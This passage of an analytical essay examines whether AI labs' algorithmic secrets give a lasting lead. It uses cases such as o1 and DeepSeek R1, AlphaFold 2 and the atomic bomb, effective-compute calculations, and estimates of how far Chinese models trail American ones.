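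Leaks are possible too. OpenAI made its breakthrough in 2023, under the codename Q* and later Strawberry, according to *Inside OpenAI's quest to make AI do anything for you*. The press had reported the codename by that November, ten months before o1 came out. That gave researchers at other labs time to ask friends at OpenAI about it, but there is no public evidence that the training method leaked.

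Much of the groundwork for o1 had already been published. In *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, Willison described o1 as an extension of the "think step by step" prompts researchers had been using since 2022. None of the techniques OpenAI combined was individually new. DeepSeek had published its GRPO training method seven months before o1 appeared.

Rivals were also working towards the same goal. According to Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*, many leading labs had long wanted to combine language models with the kind of reinforcement learning behind AlphaGo. Groups that start from the same literature often reach the same result independently. Wiener recalled that three American military projects in the Second World War each had to solve the same equation because secrecy kept them from sharing the answer. A lab with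 a lot of compute may have an additional advantage, since some methods prove useful only in large training runs.

DeepSeek's timing is fairly consistent with independent work. Interconnects notes that this kind of training needs a very strong base model, and DeepSeek released R1 less than four weeks after V3, the model it was built on. DeepSeek may have been waiting for a good enough base model more than for news from OpenAI. That explanation is harder to believe for five developers at once. The published literature and earlier projects probably explain why they were able to build reasoning models, and o1 probably explains why so many of them put enough effort into it that autumn.

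R1 in turn encouraged other companies, including some that already knew how to train such models. Liu (2026) describes excitement among Moonshot's algorithm researchers after R1's success. Many people had doubted that a little-known Chinese start-up could win international respect with a good model and a small budget, and DeepSeek had shown that it could. Moonshot had shown its own reasoning model two months earlier, so R1's success changed its estimate of the reward more than its knowledge of the method.

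### AlphaFold 2

Copying is much less likely in the case of AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting a protein's shape from its chemical sequence. DeepMind showed its results on 30 November 2020 at a scientific contest, where the program had a median score of 92.4 out of 100. Nobody outside the company could run the program. DeepMind published a short summary and gave a talk about the network's design, but it did not release the full method or code until 15 July 2021.

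By then a small academic team led by David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington had built a program called RoseTTAFold. Epoch AI describes it as pretty close to a reproduction, achieved within seven months with limited public information. RoseTTAFold was somewhat less accurate but good enough to be useful to biologists.

The team could not have trained its program on many of AlphaFold 2's predictions, because DeepMind had published few of them by then. There is also no sign of a leak. Shared knowledge is a much stronger explanation. Baker's laboratory had worked on protein structure for decades and already had one of the best prediction programs, and both groups could train on the same public database of known structures. Its work was not fully independent, though, because its researchers said they had built on ideas from DeepMind's talk, which told them something about the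 method as well as the fact that it worked. The AlphaFold 2 case is therefore good evidence that experts can reconstruct a method from an outline, but weaker evidence about what they could have done with the scores alone.

### Claude Mythos in 2026

Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 also demonstrated a capability for hacking, which Zhipu's GLM-5.3 rivalled less than six months later. Copying probably played a larger part here than in the AlphaFold case, since Zhipu had been distilling another American company's model for the same skills. Ordinary progress would have helped too, because models that get better at programming and reasoning usually get better at finding software flaws. The announcement may have mattered mainly by showing Zhipu which skills were worth pursuing. Nobody outside Zhipu can say how much later GLM-5.3 would have reached that level if Anthropic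 had not announced Mythos.

The security firms Vidoc and Aisle matched some of Mythos's results with older open-weight models, but they were examining code that Anthropic had already shown to be vulnerable. Finding a flaw in a program known to have one is easier than checking thousands of programs that may have none, so their success probably overstates what the older models could have found without Anthropic's announcement.

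### Demonstrations that rivals were slow to match

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and Google and Anthropic didn't have models that most people considered its equal until about a year later. Both companies had excellent researchers and knew the basic recipe, but they still had to assemble the chips and data and complete a very large training run. By contrast, Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI’s Latest Rivals Are Getting Help From… OpenAI* that developers found it easier to catch up with OpenAI in reasoning than in traditional large language models. A developer that already had a strong base model could add reasoning to it for comparatively little money.

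How quickly rivals catch up also depends on the leader's pace. Jerry Tworek, a former senior researcher at OpenAI, blames the company's mistakes and slowness for Google's success in catching up, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's former top researcher says Google caught up because OpenAI stumbled*. If he is right, Google caught up partly because OpenAI failed to keep advancing, and the effect of demonstrating a capability was smaller than it appears.

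Hardware can take much longer. In 2006 the Dutch company ASML delivered its first experimental machines for printing chips with extreme ultraviolet light. Its Japanese competitors, Nikon and Canon, had studied the same technique and could see that it worked, but neither ever sold such a machine. Seeing it work did not give them the experience of ASML's specialised suppliers, who had spent years learning to make extremely smooth mirrors and a light source that fires a laser at droplets of molten tin.

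A rival may also decide that the prize isn't worth the money. The Soviet Union spent heavily on landing people on the Moon but could not get its giant rocket to fly. It gave up a few years after the American landing of 1969, when there was little prestige left in coming second. No other country has landed people there since. In the earlier example, a demonstration can raise the chance of success to nearly 100 per cent, but a project that costs 1 and pays 0.5 would still lose money.

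### What Hiroshima gave away

Wiener thought the bombing of Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 had given away the one secret about the atomic bomb that the United States might have kept, which was that it could be built. He expected other countries to need "merely a few years" to build their own once they knew.

Werner Heisenberg, who had been a leader of the German uranium project, was a prisoner in an English country house when he heard the news, and at first he refused to believe it. That evening he told a colleague that a bomb would need about a ton of uranium-235, far too much to be practical. Eight days later he gave the other prisoners a lecture with a much smaller and roughly correct figure. He had some clues from the radio and newspapers, but he corrected his answer mainly because he now knew it had to be wrong, though he still had no uranium-235 to make a bomb with.

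Most of the work of building the bomb was producing enriched uranium and plutonium. About nine-tenths of the American project's money went on plants to make them, and less than a tenth on developing the weapons. Other countries had to build similar plants even after they knew the bomb worked.

| Country | Decision to build, or to speed up | First test | Time since Hiroshima | Outside help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
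| Soviet Union | August 1945 | August 1949 | 4 years | Spies in the American project |
| Britain | January 1947 | October 1952 | 7 years | British scientists who had worked at Los Alamos |
| France | December 1954 | February 1960 | 14½ years | A few scientists from the wartime project in Canada |
| China | January 1955 | October 1964 | 19 years | Soviet training and equipment until about 1960 |

Much of the delay in France and China came before they decided to build a bomb. The four countries took between four and ten years after making that decision, which is not far from Wiener's prediction. But none of them relied on the demonstration alone. Six days after Hiroshima, the American government published the Smyth Report, an official account of the project that described the main ways of producing fissile material. The Soviet Union also had the design of the plutonium bomb dropped on Nagasaki,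 which its spies had supplied.

Hiroshima mainly changed how much the Soviet government was willing to spend on a bomb. Stalin already knew about the American project, but he did not put his security chief, Lavrentiy Beria, in charge of a crash programme until two weeks after the bombing. Even with a stolen design and almost unlimited priority, the programme took nearly three years to start a reactor that could make plutonium in quantity, and another year to test a bomb.

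A rival AI developer that already has a large data centre and a strong base model is in a much better position than the Soviet Union was in 1945, because it can try a new training method on equipment it already owns. If a new capability needed ten times as many chips as the rival had, the rival would still learn from a demonstration what to buy, but it would then have to wait for the chips.

### Keeping the result itself secret

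A developer can close this channel only if it doesn't sell the capability or show it to outsiders, and the capability's effects don't reveal it. Selling a model while hiding its training method closes the channel only partly. Even if OpenAI had published nothing about o1, customers would have noticed that the model took a long time to answer hard questions and that they were paying for reasoning they couldn't see. A good researcher could have inferred the general idea behind the model from those two facts.

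Restricting sales of a model does little to hide a capability if the developer announces it. Anthropic could have said nothing about Mythos, but it wanted software makers to fix the flaws the model had found. Even if it had stayed silent, the repairs might have aroused suspicion, since rivals would have noticed a sudden run of fixes for old flaws in widely used programs. A government that used such a model only for spying could hide the capability better, until a victim worked out what had happened.

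The few known cases suggest that a model can stay out of public view for some months. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and announced it seven months later. OpenAI's work on reasoning stayed unreleased for longer, but the press learned the codename within the year. The Claude Code leak exposed signs of another unannounced model. These cases are a biased sample, because outsiders cannot count the models a company has kept hidden. They also show only what the public knew, and a foreign intelligence service may have known more.

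The work is too large to conceal easily in full. Epoch AI expects frontier labs soon to have data centres that cost tens of billions of dollars each and contain millions of chips. It says the current construction boom in the United States is larger than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme were at their peaks. Satellites can photograph the buildings, and suppliers and investors know roughly what the companies are buying. But all the leading labs are building at once, and satellite images don't show how capable the model inside a data centre is. Outsiders can use a company's spending to estimate how much it could train, but they learn little from it about what the company has discovered.

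Changes in a company's behaviour may reveal more. If it suddenly hires chemists, stops publishing on one subject or moves its best engineers off its products, competitors will wonder why. A model that speeds up research should also lead to better products, unless the company holds those back as well. Rivals could still wrongly credit the improvement to more chips, so the company might hide the cause for some time even as its lead visibly grew.

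A rival doesn't have to be certain before it acts. In the example of the project that costs 1 and pays 5, a believable rumour that raised the estimated chance of success from 10 to 25 per cent would justify starting. Hiding a result also achieves less when rivals already expect it. Most frontier developers are now convinced that better reasoning and automated research are worth pursuing, and they will keep spending on both whether or not a competitor announces a success. Secrecy would delay them most if they had considered a capability impossible or had not thought of building it.

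## Are algorithmic secrets worth more than computing power?

Aschenbrenner thought American algorithmic secrets could be worth having 10 to 100 times as much compute, while export controls on chips raised China's computing costs perhaps threefold. Checking that comparison requires a common unit for methods and chips. Researchers use effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency gained from better methods and data. Suppose a developer trains a model with 10^25 FLOP, using new methods that need a third as much compute as its old ones to reach the same performance. The compute-equivalent gain is 3, and the effective compute is 3 × 10^25 FLOP.

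### Turning a lead in methods into compute

If algorithmic efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, a lead of L years in methods is equivalent to having g^L times as much compute. Aschenbrenner assumed that efficiency improves by half an order of magnitude a year, or about 3.2-fold. At that rate, a two-year lead is equivalent to 10 times as much compute, and a four-year lead to 100 times as much. The table shows how much the advantage depends on g.

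| Yearly gain in efficiency | Value of a six-month lead | Value of a nine-month lead | Lead worth ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 1.2× | 1.4× | 5.7 years |
| 1.9-fold (doubling every 13 months) | 1.4× | 1.6× | 3.6 years |
| 3-fold | 1.7× | 2.3× | 2.1 years |
| 10-fold | 3.2× | 5.6× | 1 year |
| 50-fold | 7.1× | 18.8× | 7 months |

A lead is also smaller than the total progress the leader makes. In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner expected algorithmic secrets worth several orders of magnitude of compute to accumulate between 2024 and AGI. All of that would count as a lead only if rivals invented nothing in the meantime. If two countries start level and one progresses half as fast as the other, the leader is two years ahead after four years. At Aschenbrenner's rate, the leader's total progress over those four years would be worth 100 times as much compute, but its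 lead would be worth only 10 times as much.

### How fast methods improve

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) gives the best-known estimate of g. It fits a statistical model to results from hundreds of language models released between 2012 and 2023. It finds that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance fell about threefold a year, or some 22,000-fold in roughly a decade, which is very close to Aschenbrenner's figure.

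In a later essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho's best guess was higher, at 10-fold a year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between 2-fold and 50-fold. This guess covers all training, including the post-training that produces reasoning models, whereas the 2024 estimate covered only pretraining. Ho also collected other researchers' estimates for pretraining, which ranged from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year, including error margins. Ho called the evidence "pretty shoddy" but thought it supported a gain of several times a year, because different approaches led to the same conclusion.

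Algorithmic progress is hard to measure, mostly because the data are poor. Companies rarely disclose how much compute they used, and most tests become too easy within a few years to keep tracking progress. Researchers often choose a level of performance and look for models that reached it with less and less compute, but they may find only a handful. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolating from those two models alone would give a fivefold gain every month, or more than 200-million-fold a year.

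The 2024 estimate also assumed that every developer had equally good methods at any given time. Parker Whitfill pointed out that developers with better methods tend to have more compute too, which makes it hard to separate the effects of the two. Ho accepts that the estimated growth rate could be as much as nine times too high as a result. Test results can also mislead because developers may improve their models more at the tested tasks than at everything else.

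### How much of the gain comes from data

Ho found it hard to believe that algorithms alone had improved 10-fold a year. DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after OpenAI's GPT-2, so that rate would make it about a million times more efficient, yet the two models are fairly similar in design. Ho suspected that much of the improvement came from better training data.

An experiment by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and others, published in September 2026 as *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, supports this. They took a published training recipe and a public collection of text from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained small models on different combinations, using up to 10^19 FLOP for each. The newest data gave a 12-fold gain over the oldest, and the newest recipe gave a 3.7-fold gain. Changing both at once gave a gain of about 1.57-fold a year, roughly half the estimate of Ho and colleagues.

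They did not conclude that work on models was unimportant. Many changes to models keep very large training runs from failing or running out of memory, so they make little difference to a small run. Careful selection of data may also help small models more than large ones, since a large model has room to learn from mediocre text. The experiment left out reinforcement learning and text written by other models, both of which have become much more important since 2024.

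If data matter this much, secrecy about methods protects less of the yearly gain than g suggests. Patel's team used only public collections, which any competitor could download. A rival can also pay experts to write examples or buy training environments from the companies that supply American labs. A developer can keep its own cleaned data secret, and the size of the files makes them hard to steal. Ten trillion tokens take up about 40 terabytes, compared with one terabyte for the model in RAND's example. But the program that cleaned the data may be only a few pages long, and a rival that had it could clean its own copy of the web.

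### LSTMs, transformers and scale

The formula g^L also assumes that a method is equally useful to everyone. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested that assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) by training small models with old and new methods. The most important comparison was between the transformer and the design it replaced, long short-term memory (LSTM). An LSTM reads text one piece at a time and carries forward a summary of what it has read, whereas a transformer can compare all the pieces directly.

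Researchers trained transformers and LSTMs of several sizes on the same web text. The largest transformer had 29 million weights and the largest LSTM 11 million, both tiny by current standards. For each design, they plotted the best prediction error against compute and fitted a curve. In the smallest runs, the LSTM needed 6.3 times as much compute as the transformer to reach the same error. In runs about 30 times larger, it needed 26 times as much. The transformer is therefore a scale-dependent innovation, meaning its compute-equivalent gain grows with compute.

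Most other changes had small effects that did not grow. Gundlach and colleagues built a "Retro" transformer by undoing four later improvements to the original design, including a change to how the model tracks word order. Testing the improvements separately suggested a combined gain of 3.4-fold, but the actual gain was only 1.3-fold. Methods can overlap, so multiplying the published gains for a list of secrets will overstate what the list is worth.

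The second scale-dependent change was Chinchilla scaling, DeepMind's correction for models trained on too little text. OpenAI's earlier rule, based on small training runs, was to put most extra compute into larger models. This mistake reduced efficiency slightly in small runs and more in large ones. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the gain from the two formulas, without training more models. They estimated that it was 3.7-fold at the compute leading developers used in 2023 and nearly tenfold at 2025 levels.

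They then combined these results and added a twofold gain from other researchers' work on mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. They also extended the curves to much larger training runs.

| Training compute | What the comparison includes | Gain over an LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| About 10^15 FLOP | Modern transformer, measured | 6.3× |
| About 3 × 10^16 FLOP | Modern transformer, measured | 26× |
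| 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the 2023 frontier | All the changes, extrapolated | 6,930× |
| 2 × 10^23 FLOP, the 2025 frontier | All the changes, extrapolated | 21,400× |

The 21,400-fold gain is the product of 846-fold from the move from LSTMs to early transformers, nearly 10-fold from Chinchilla scaling, and about 2.6-fold from everything else. Gundlach and colleagues therefore compared the logarithms of the gains. By that measure, the first two changes, which both depend on scale, make up 91 per cent of the total.

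Most of the gain from algorithms may therefore have come from a few inventions that became more valuable as companies bought more chips, rather than from a steady stream of new ones. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* compares the 21,400-fold gain with the 155-fold gain developers would have seen if training runs had stayed at 10^18 FLOP. Gundlach and colleagues give an even lower figure for runs of that size, about 20-fold over ten years, which is less than the 32-fold improvement they would expect from computer hardware in the same period.

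Forethought spreads the gains over the eight years from 2017, so the 155-fold gain at fixed compute becomes a doubling every 13 months and the full gain a doubling every seven months. Gundlach and colleagues start in 2012, and over those 13 years the same totals come to about 1.5-fold a year at fixed compute and 2.2-fold a year for the full gain. At 1.5-fold a year, a developer would need a lead of almost six years for its methods to be worth ten times as much compute.

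### How far to trust the extrapolation

The LSTM runs used less than 10^17 FLOP, but the largest figure in the table applies to runs about two million times bigger. Ho called this extrapolation heroic. If the fitted curves overstated the gain by a further 25 per cent with each tenfold increase in compute, they would overstate it almost fourfold after six such increases.

The LSTMs may also have done worse than they could have. Thousands of researchers have spent years learning to train large transformers, while few have tried to do the same for LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues greatly improved their own LSTMs just by switching off a standard technique called dropout, and more tuning might narrow the gap with transformers further. They later lowered their estimate of the gain up to 2023 from 6,930-fold to 3,360-fold, or about 2.1-fold a year, with a range of 485-fold to 35,860-fold. Scale-dependent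 changes still made up 88 per cent of the revised gain.

Gundlach and colleagues' conclusion that algorithmic gains depend on scale may be more reliable than their totals. They measured the growth from 6.3-fold to 26-fold, and other researchers have found that transformers improve faster with scale than LSTMs at speech recognition. Forethought argues that Gundlach and colleagues may even have understated scale dependence, because they gave mixture-of-experts models a fixed twofold gain. Two other studies found gains of about 7-fold at 10^22 FLOP and 20-fold at 10^20 FLOP, and in both the gain grew with compute.

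It is much less clear whether recent methods follow the same pattern. Reinforcement learning for reasoning seems to need a fairly capable starting model, because training can't reinforce correct answers that the model never produces. But nobody has published a curve for reasoning like the one Gundlach and colleagues produced for transformers.

### What a stolen method is worth to a rival with fewer chips

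Suppose the leader has 10 units of compute and a rival has 1. The leader invents a method that makes its compute 26 times as effective. The same method would make the rival's compute only 10 times as effective, because the rival trains smaller models. This increase from 10 to 26 roughly matches how quickly the transformer's advantage grew with scale in the small experiments.

| Situation | Leader's effective compute | Rival's effective compute | Leader's advantage |
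|---|---|---|---|
| Before the invention | 10 | 1 | 10× |
| The leader keeps the method secret | 260 | 1 | 260× |
| The rival steals the method | 260 | 10 | 26× |

The theft removes nine-tenths of the leader's advantage, so the leader has good reason to prevent it. But even after the theft, the leader is further ahead than if nobody had invented the method. This makes a leak less dangerous than Aschenbrenner suggested for a developer with more chips than its rival, but worse for one with fewer, because the rival would gain more from the invention than the inventor would.

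Scale-dependent methods also become harder to keep secret as compute grows, because their advantage becomes easier to notice. Forethought imagines a world in which nobody had discovered the transformer by 2026. A researcher who tried a clumsy version might get a 100-fold improvement over an LSTM instead of the 1,000-fold improvement of a good version, but even that would be hard to miss. In 2017 the difference was smaller, so it took more skill to see that the idea was worth pursuing. A country that keeps such a method secret from a rival with plenty of chips should expect the rival to find it before long.

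A rival short of chips has more trouble finding methods that work at large scale, which is an argument for keeping them secret. Alex Paino, who worked on pretraining for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas look good in small experiments but disappoint in large ones. A company learns which ideas work by running large experiments, and a leaked list of the successes would give the rival information it lacks the chips to produce. The rival would benefit less from each method than the leader does, but it might never have found those methods alone.

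Two other studies from 2025 suggest that small developers can still make substantial advances. In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues tested methods on small models and found that those that did not depend on scale gave a combined gain of up to 3.5-fold. They concluded that restrictions on chips could not stop all progress. For one of these methods, a way of representing word order called rotary encoding, they measured a 1.7-fold gain, but Gundlach and colleagues measured only 1.4-fold. A richer competitor could use the same methods, so even a full 3.5-fold gain would not help small developers narrow the gap.

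Peter Barnett's *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* examines how much compute it took to invent 36 methods that Meta used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek used in V3. A team with only eight of Nvidia's H100 chips, or with no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2, could have invented half of them. Secrecy would do little to keep methods that take so little compute to invent from a Chinese developer with thousands of chips.

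Barnett's count treats all 36 methods as equal, though. If the gains are as concentrated as Gundlach and colleagues think, the half that took less compute to develop could account for much less than half of the improvement. The count also covers only methods that ended up in successful models, so it leaves out the failures developers have to pay for. Barnett found that the compute used for the more compute-intensive inventions was doubling every year, so small teams may find it harder to contribute in future.

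### How far behind Chinese models are

American developers currently gain more from their chips than they would from a few months' lead in methods. Epoch AI thinks Chinese developers' roughly tenfold disadvantage in compute has probably not changed much over time. If methods improve threefold a year, American methods would have to be more than two years ahead to match that advantage in compute. If they were only seven months ahead, methods would have to improve about 52-fold a year to match it, which is just beyond the top of Ho's range.

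Nobody can observe the lead in methods directly, so analysts measure how long Chinese models take to match American ones. On Epoch AI's index, which combines the results of many tests, Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, ranging from four to 14 months.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has reached similar results. In April 2026, CAISI (2026) found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind. Its next major test was of GLM-5.2, which Zhipu released in June. *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from the previous December, a gap of six months. At hacking, it matched a Claude model from February, a gap of only four months.

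In July, some observers concluded from Moonshot's Kimi K3 that China had closed the gap with American AI. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the model beat the best models on sale from Anthropic and OpenAI at designing web pages and similar interfaces. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that the usual lag of six to eight months had disappeared, according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. But the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), based on testing by the British and American governments, found it significantly worse at hacking than the newest American models.

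Other reports compare test scores instead of dates. In July, *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) cited figures from Bloomberg Intelligence, a research firm, putting the performance gap at 6 per cent in June, down from an average of 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state-owned newspaper China Daily, put the gap at about 3 per cent in October. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) also describes the gap between the best American and Chinese models as almost gone.

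Models with similar scores can differ greatly in ability, because many tests have become too easy. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6 per cent on a school mathematics competition, slightly more than Anthropic's Opus 4.8. But on an unpublished CAISI test, in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7 per cent, Opus 4.8 scored 60.7 per cent and Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 80.1 per cent. Developers can't train their models for a test they have never seen, so the second result is probably a better guide to ordinary work.

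Even when analysts measure the lag in months, their estimates depend on how they compare models. The blogger scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that companies release models only every few weeks or months, so a Chinese model rarely has exactly the same score as an earlier American one. An analyst can compare it with the American model that scored just above or just below it, or draw smooth curves through both countries' results.

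Epoch AI has found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have been an average of four months, or 8 points on its index, behind the best closed ones. But it also reports that the frontier has advanced by about 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate 8 points would take almost seven months.

A lag of six to nine months still seems the best general estimate for late 2026, with smaller gaps on some tasks. The overall lag may be growing again. At the end of November, Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the gap could be as much as nine months, and pointed to export controls and the American campaign against distillation.

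### Why the lag does not measure secrets

If secret methods caused Chinese developers' whole lag, at a threefold gain a year those secrets would be worth about 1.7 to 2.3 times as much compute, far below Aschenbrenner's 10 to 100 times. But Chinese developers also have fewer chips, which could explain the lag without any secrets.

Suppose a Chinese developer learned every American method on the day it was invented, but had only a tenth as much compute for each training run. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute used in frontier training runs has grown 4.2-fold a year. If methods also improve threefold a year, effective compute at the frontier grows 12.6-fold a year. American developers would have had a tenth of their present effective compute about 11 months ago, so the Chinese developer would be about 11 months behind, which is longer than the lag analysts usually find.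 If methods improve 10-fold a year, the predicted lag is a little over seven months, almost exactly the average lag Epoch AI found.

Chinese developers have probably done better than the first calculation predicts partly because they distil American models. If distillation narrows the tenfold gap to about 3.3-fold, then with a seven-month lag, American methods could be about three months ahead if methods improve threefold a year, or five months ahead if they improve tenfold. These figures are rough because the tenfold gap is in companies' total compute, and the gap between individual training runs may be smaller. If it is, secret methods could account for more of the lag.

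The measured lag can also understate the American lead. CAISI's comparison with DeepSeek covered only publicly released models, and American labs keep some of their best work to themselves. On a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, Mythos Preview scored 57.2 per cent and GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 per cent. A lag based on public models may therefore leave out any advantage from methods that no outsider has seen in use.

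Some of the gap may also come from different aims. Epoch AI suggests that Chinese companies may want cheap models more than the most capable ones. Kimi K3 cost 40 per cent less to use than Opus 4.8, according to Axios. A company whose best engineers work on lowering prices can fall behind in capability even if it knows everything its competitors know. American labs can also use their own best models to speed up their research, which increases their lead without depending on any particular secret.

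The lag also reflects whatever Chinese developers have already learned from American ones. A small American lead in methods today might therefore mean either that American secrets were never worth much or that they were very valuable but leaked.

### Aschenbrenner's forecast after two and a half years

In June 2024 Aschenbrenner expected American labs to be years ahead by default if they could defend their secrets. He thought the next couple of years would bring much larger differences between labs, between countries, and between closed and open models.

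He correctly named reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data as the likely successors to plain pretraining, and three months later OpenAI released its first reasoning model. He was also right that the leading American labs would keep their main advances to themselves.

His forecast of a growing gap has done badly. Chinese and open-weight models are months behind, not years, and the longest gap in Epoch AI's record is 14 months. His view still had some support in the spring of 2026, when Epoch AI quoted Zhipu's chief executive, Tang Jie, as saying that the gap might be widening. Two months later, Zhipu released GLM-5.2, which was only half a year behind.

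He also expected China to get stuck at the data wall unless it obtained American breakthroughs. DeepSeek got past the wall with a reinforcement learning method it had published before OpenAI announced o1. The forecast would look much better if DeepSeek had stolen the recipe, but there is no public evidence that it did.

Aschenbrenner wrote that American labs would be far ahead "unless they instantly leak the algorithmic secrets". Harris and Harris believe that China had already penetrated all the frontier labs, in which case his condition was never met. But the public record shows that Chinese companies also copied models that American companies sold, learned from demonstrations and did original research, which could also explain how they kept up. Aschenbrenner gave little weight to any of these, and stopping leaks from the labs would not have prevented them.

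The checkable part of the forecast was therefore mostly wrong, at least for models the public can see. His explanation for how China would keep up remains unproven. It would gain support if investigators found that Chinese labs had used unpublished American methods they could not have worked out from a product.

### A method that no amount of compute can replace

The best counterargument in favor of secrecy is that effective compute may be the wrong measure for the most important inventions. A compute-equivalent gain exists only if the old method could reach the new level with enough compute. Gundlach and colleagues note that some algorithms stop improving at a certain point, so matching a better one would take "infinite" compute. No number of chips can then make up for the missing idea, so the formula g^L does not apply.

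Aschenbrenner had this kind of invention in mind when he wrote about the data wall. He compared the breakthrough needed to overcome it to self-play, which let DeepMind's AlphaGo improve beyond the human games it had studied. If only one country had such a method, it would lead no matter how many chips its rivals bought.

Gundlach and colleagues' results give this argument some support. Most of the progress they measured came from two changes, separated by long periods of minor improvement. If that pattern continues, the average yearly gain is a poor guide to the value of the next big idea. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist until 2024, also expects new ideas to matter more. According to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), he described 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling and expected another age of research to begin in 2026. He has a stake in that prediction,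 because his company, Safe Superintelligence, has raised $3 billion and disclosed very little about its work.

Reasoning models are the best recent test. Ho and another Epoch AI researcher, Arden Berg, estimated that the first ones improved results on some mathematics and science tests as much as about 10 times the pretraining compute would have. One change in training therefore produced a gain as large as the whole American advantage in chips. Yet DeepSeek had a comparable model within months of o1's release, so OpenAI had the method to itself only briefly after announcing it.

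A future paradigm could be harder to copy, because rivals might not guess it from the product or its inventor might use it only inside the company. It would then be worth far more than the six or nine months of ordinary progress in the table, particularly if it let AI systems do most AI research. Secrecy would also matter more if the method worked on modest hardware, because a rival with few chips could use it as soon as it leaked.

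However, companies have a harder time choosing early which methods to protect when the gains depend on scale. No one could have told from the transformer's sixfold gain in the smallest experiments how much larger the gain would become. To be safe, a company would have to guard many promising ideas from the start, most of which would turn out to be worth very little.
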